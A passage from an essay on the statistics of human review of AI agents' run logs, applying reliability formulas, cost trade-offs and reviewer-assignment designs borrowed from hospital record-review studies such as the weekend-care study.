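Epidemiologists have a standard correction for such counts, which *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* reviews:

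true share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (sensitivity − false-flag rate)

For agent A this gives (0.1935 − 0.17) / (0.64 − 0.17), or 5%. But the laboratory needs an accurate false-flag rate. If it believes the rate is 15% when it is 17%, it will estimate that 9% of agent A's decisions are bad. If it believes the rate is 20%, the estimate is negative. The correction also doesn't reduce the 4,600 decisions needed, because it increases the noise in proportion to the difference.

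### The reliability of an agent's average

Average scores avoid the cut-off, but they still contain noise from two sources. Runs of the same agent differ in quality, and reviewers differ about the same run. Reliability here has the meaning that Abel and Lyratzopoulos give it for hospitals, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in performance. Call the variance between agents' true averages *A*, the variance between runs of one agent *D*, and the variance of reviewers' errors *E*. If reviewers read *n* runs of each agent and each run gets *k* reviews, the reliability of an agent's average is

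*R* = *A* / (*A* + *D*/*n* + *E*/(*nk*))

More runs shrink both kinds of noise, while more reviews per run shrink only the last term.

Suppose reviewers give each run one overall score from 1 to 6. Agents' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.2, runs of the same agent 0.6, and reviewers' errors 0.8, so the variances are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.64. With 100 runs per agent and one review per run, the noise variance in an agent's average score is (0.36 + 0.64) / 100 = 0.01, and the reliability is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8. With two reviews per run, the noise variance over *n* runs is (0.36 + 0.32) / *n*, so 68 runs give the same reliability but need 136 reviews instead of 100. The last column of the table assumes that a run costs $1,500 and a review of a whole run costs $600.

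| Reviews per run | Runs per agent for a reliability of 0.8 | Reviews per agent | Cost per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | $210,000 |
| 2 | 68 | 136 | $183,600 |
| 3 | 58 | 174 | $191,400 |
| 8 | 44 | 352 | $277,200 |

If the logs already exist, reviewing each run once is cheapest, because any second review could instead cover an unreviewed run. If the laboratory has to pay for new runs, some second reviews are worthwhile. The cheapest number of reviews per run is the square root of (*E*/*D*) × (cost of a run / cost of a review), which is 2.1 here. Beyond that, the money is better spent on more runs. Even reviewers who never erred would have to read 36 runs per agent, because an agent's performance varies from run to run.

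When a laboratory judges a single run instead of comparing agents, the differences between runs are what it wants to measure, and only reviewers' errors count as noise. With the same numbers, one review has a reliability of 0.40 / 1.04, or 0.38, and it takes the average of seven reviews to reach 0.8. In medicine, *Ranking hospitals based on preventable hospital death rates* similarly calls for several reviews of a death to judge that one case, but for many deaths to rank a hospital. A laboratory that wants to compare agents should therefore grade more runs, while one that wants to know whether a particular choice was bad should have more reviewers grade it.

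Giving every agent the same research questions can reduce the number of runs needed. If half of the variance between runs comes from differences in question difficulty, that half affects all the agents alike and drops out of the comparison, so 82 runs with one review each are enough.

If true averages and errors both follow a bell curve, a reliability of 0.8 means that two agents picked at random will be ranked in the right order only 85% of the time. With ten runs each, the reliability is 0.29 and the order is right 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

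Abel and Lyratzopoulos also warn about labels such as "better than average", because it is easier to tell a hospital from the national average than from another hospital, whose score is also noisy. With 100 runs per agent, each agent's average score has a standard error of 0.1. An agent that scores 4.22 is clearly above a field average of 4.00, but its lead over an agent at 4.05 is only 1.2 standard errors of the difference, which could easily be chance.

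### Spreading the reviewers over the agents

The formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent from one run to the next. They aren't if one person reads all of an agent's runs, because that person's severity affects every score. Suppose lasting differences in severity between reviewers account for 0.10 of the 0.64. That would be about a tenth of all the variation in scores, which is within the range that Manaseki-Holland and colleagues found. If each agent has its own reviewer, the reliability of the average then falls from 0.8 to 0.27, and adding runs can't raise it above 0.29.

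The weekend-care study assigned records so that a severe reviewer would lower every trust's score by the same amount. It compared emergency admissions at weekends and on weekdays in 20 English trusts, using 200 records from each trust, half from 2012–13 and half from 2016–17. According to the protocol, each trust's records were split into three sets: 80 from the first period to be read once, 80 from the second to be read once, and 40 to be read by two reviewers. Each set therefore needed 80 reviews, and each of the 80 reviewers got one record at random from every set. That gave each reviewer three records from every trust, 60 in all.

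The reviewers read the records in random order so that neither practice nor fatigue would favour one group. The researchers planned to check for extreme "hawks" and "doves" (harsh and lenient reviewers) after each reviewer had completed ten reviews. The sample covered all non-surgical emergency admissions, whether or not the patient died, because a change in care could change who dies and therefore which patients a sample of deaths would include.

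A laboratory could copy the layout for four agents with 100 runs each.

| | Weekend-care study | Comparison of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Compared | 20 trusts | 4 agents |
| Records or runs from each | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, read twice | 40 | 20 |
| Reviewers | 80 | 10 |
| Each reviewer reads | 3 records per trust, 60 in all | 12 runs per agent, 48 in all |
| Reviews in all | 4,800 | 480 |

Two different people must do the repeated readings, which show how large *E* is. A reviewer who has read one agent's run on a question knows how that question turned out and may judge the next agent with hindsight, so runs on the same question should go to different reviewers. The organiser should also remove the agents' names from the logs, though a reviewer may recognise an agent by its style. If a screen selected the runs, they also need the weights for flagged and unflagged runs.

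When a fifth agent arrives six months later, the panel's standards may have changed, so having the same panel score only the new runs isn't enough. The organiser can mix some of the old runs in with the new ones and have the panel score them again.

### What the weekend-care study found

*Changes in weekend and weekday care quality of emergency medical admissions* (Bion, Aldridge and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of 4,763 usable reviews by 79 reviewers. The reviewers found at least one error in about a quarter of the records. There were 0.405 errors per record at weekends and 0.411 on weekdays, so hospital care was no worse at weekends. The error rate fell by 22% between the two periods, and the odds that an error had harmed the patient fell by about half.

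Hogan and colleagues could not rule out that their reviewers had changed between the two periods. Here the same people read records from both periods in mixed order, so a drift in standards is unlikely to explain the improvement. But the reviewers could see the dates and may have expected newer care to be better.

Two reviewers of the same record hardly agreed. The reliability of a single review was 0.026 for the number of errors and 0.105 for the overall quality of care. The reviews were too unreliable to judge any one patient's care, but the study could still detect a 22% fall because it had 2,000 records from each period.

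To compare trusts, Bion and colleagues put these figures into the Spearman–Brown formula with 50 records per trust and get reliabilities of 0.568 for errors and 0.854 for quality. These values are too high, because the calculation gives the reliability of 50 reviews of the same record. A trust's 50 records come from different patients, whose care also varies, and that variation is noise when comparing trusts, just as variation between an agent's runs is noise when comparing agents.

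Another calculation in the paper does include them. The trusts' estimated effects, each based on all 200 of a trust's records, had a standard deviation of 0.28 and a standard error of about 0.15, so about 70% of the variance in the estimates reflected real differences between trusts. With 50 records per trust, the noise variance would be four times as large, and that share would drop to between 30% and 40%.

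The trusts' rankings for errors and for overall quality had a correlation of only 0.17. If both had measured the same thing, scores this reliable should have correlated at about 0.7, if not higher, because the same reviewers gave both. Two of the trusts with the lowest error rates were among the bottom three for quality. An agent might likewise make few identifiable mistakes and still choose dull or hopeless lines of work. A laboratory should therefore decide which score it will rank agents by before it sees either ranking.
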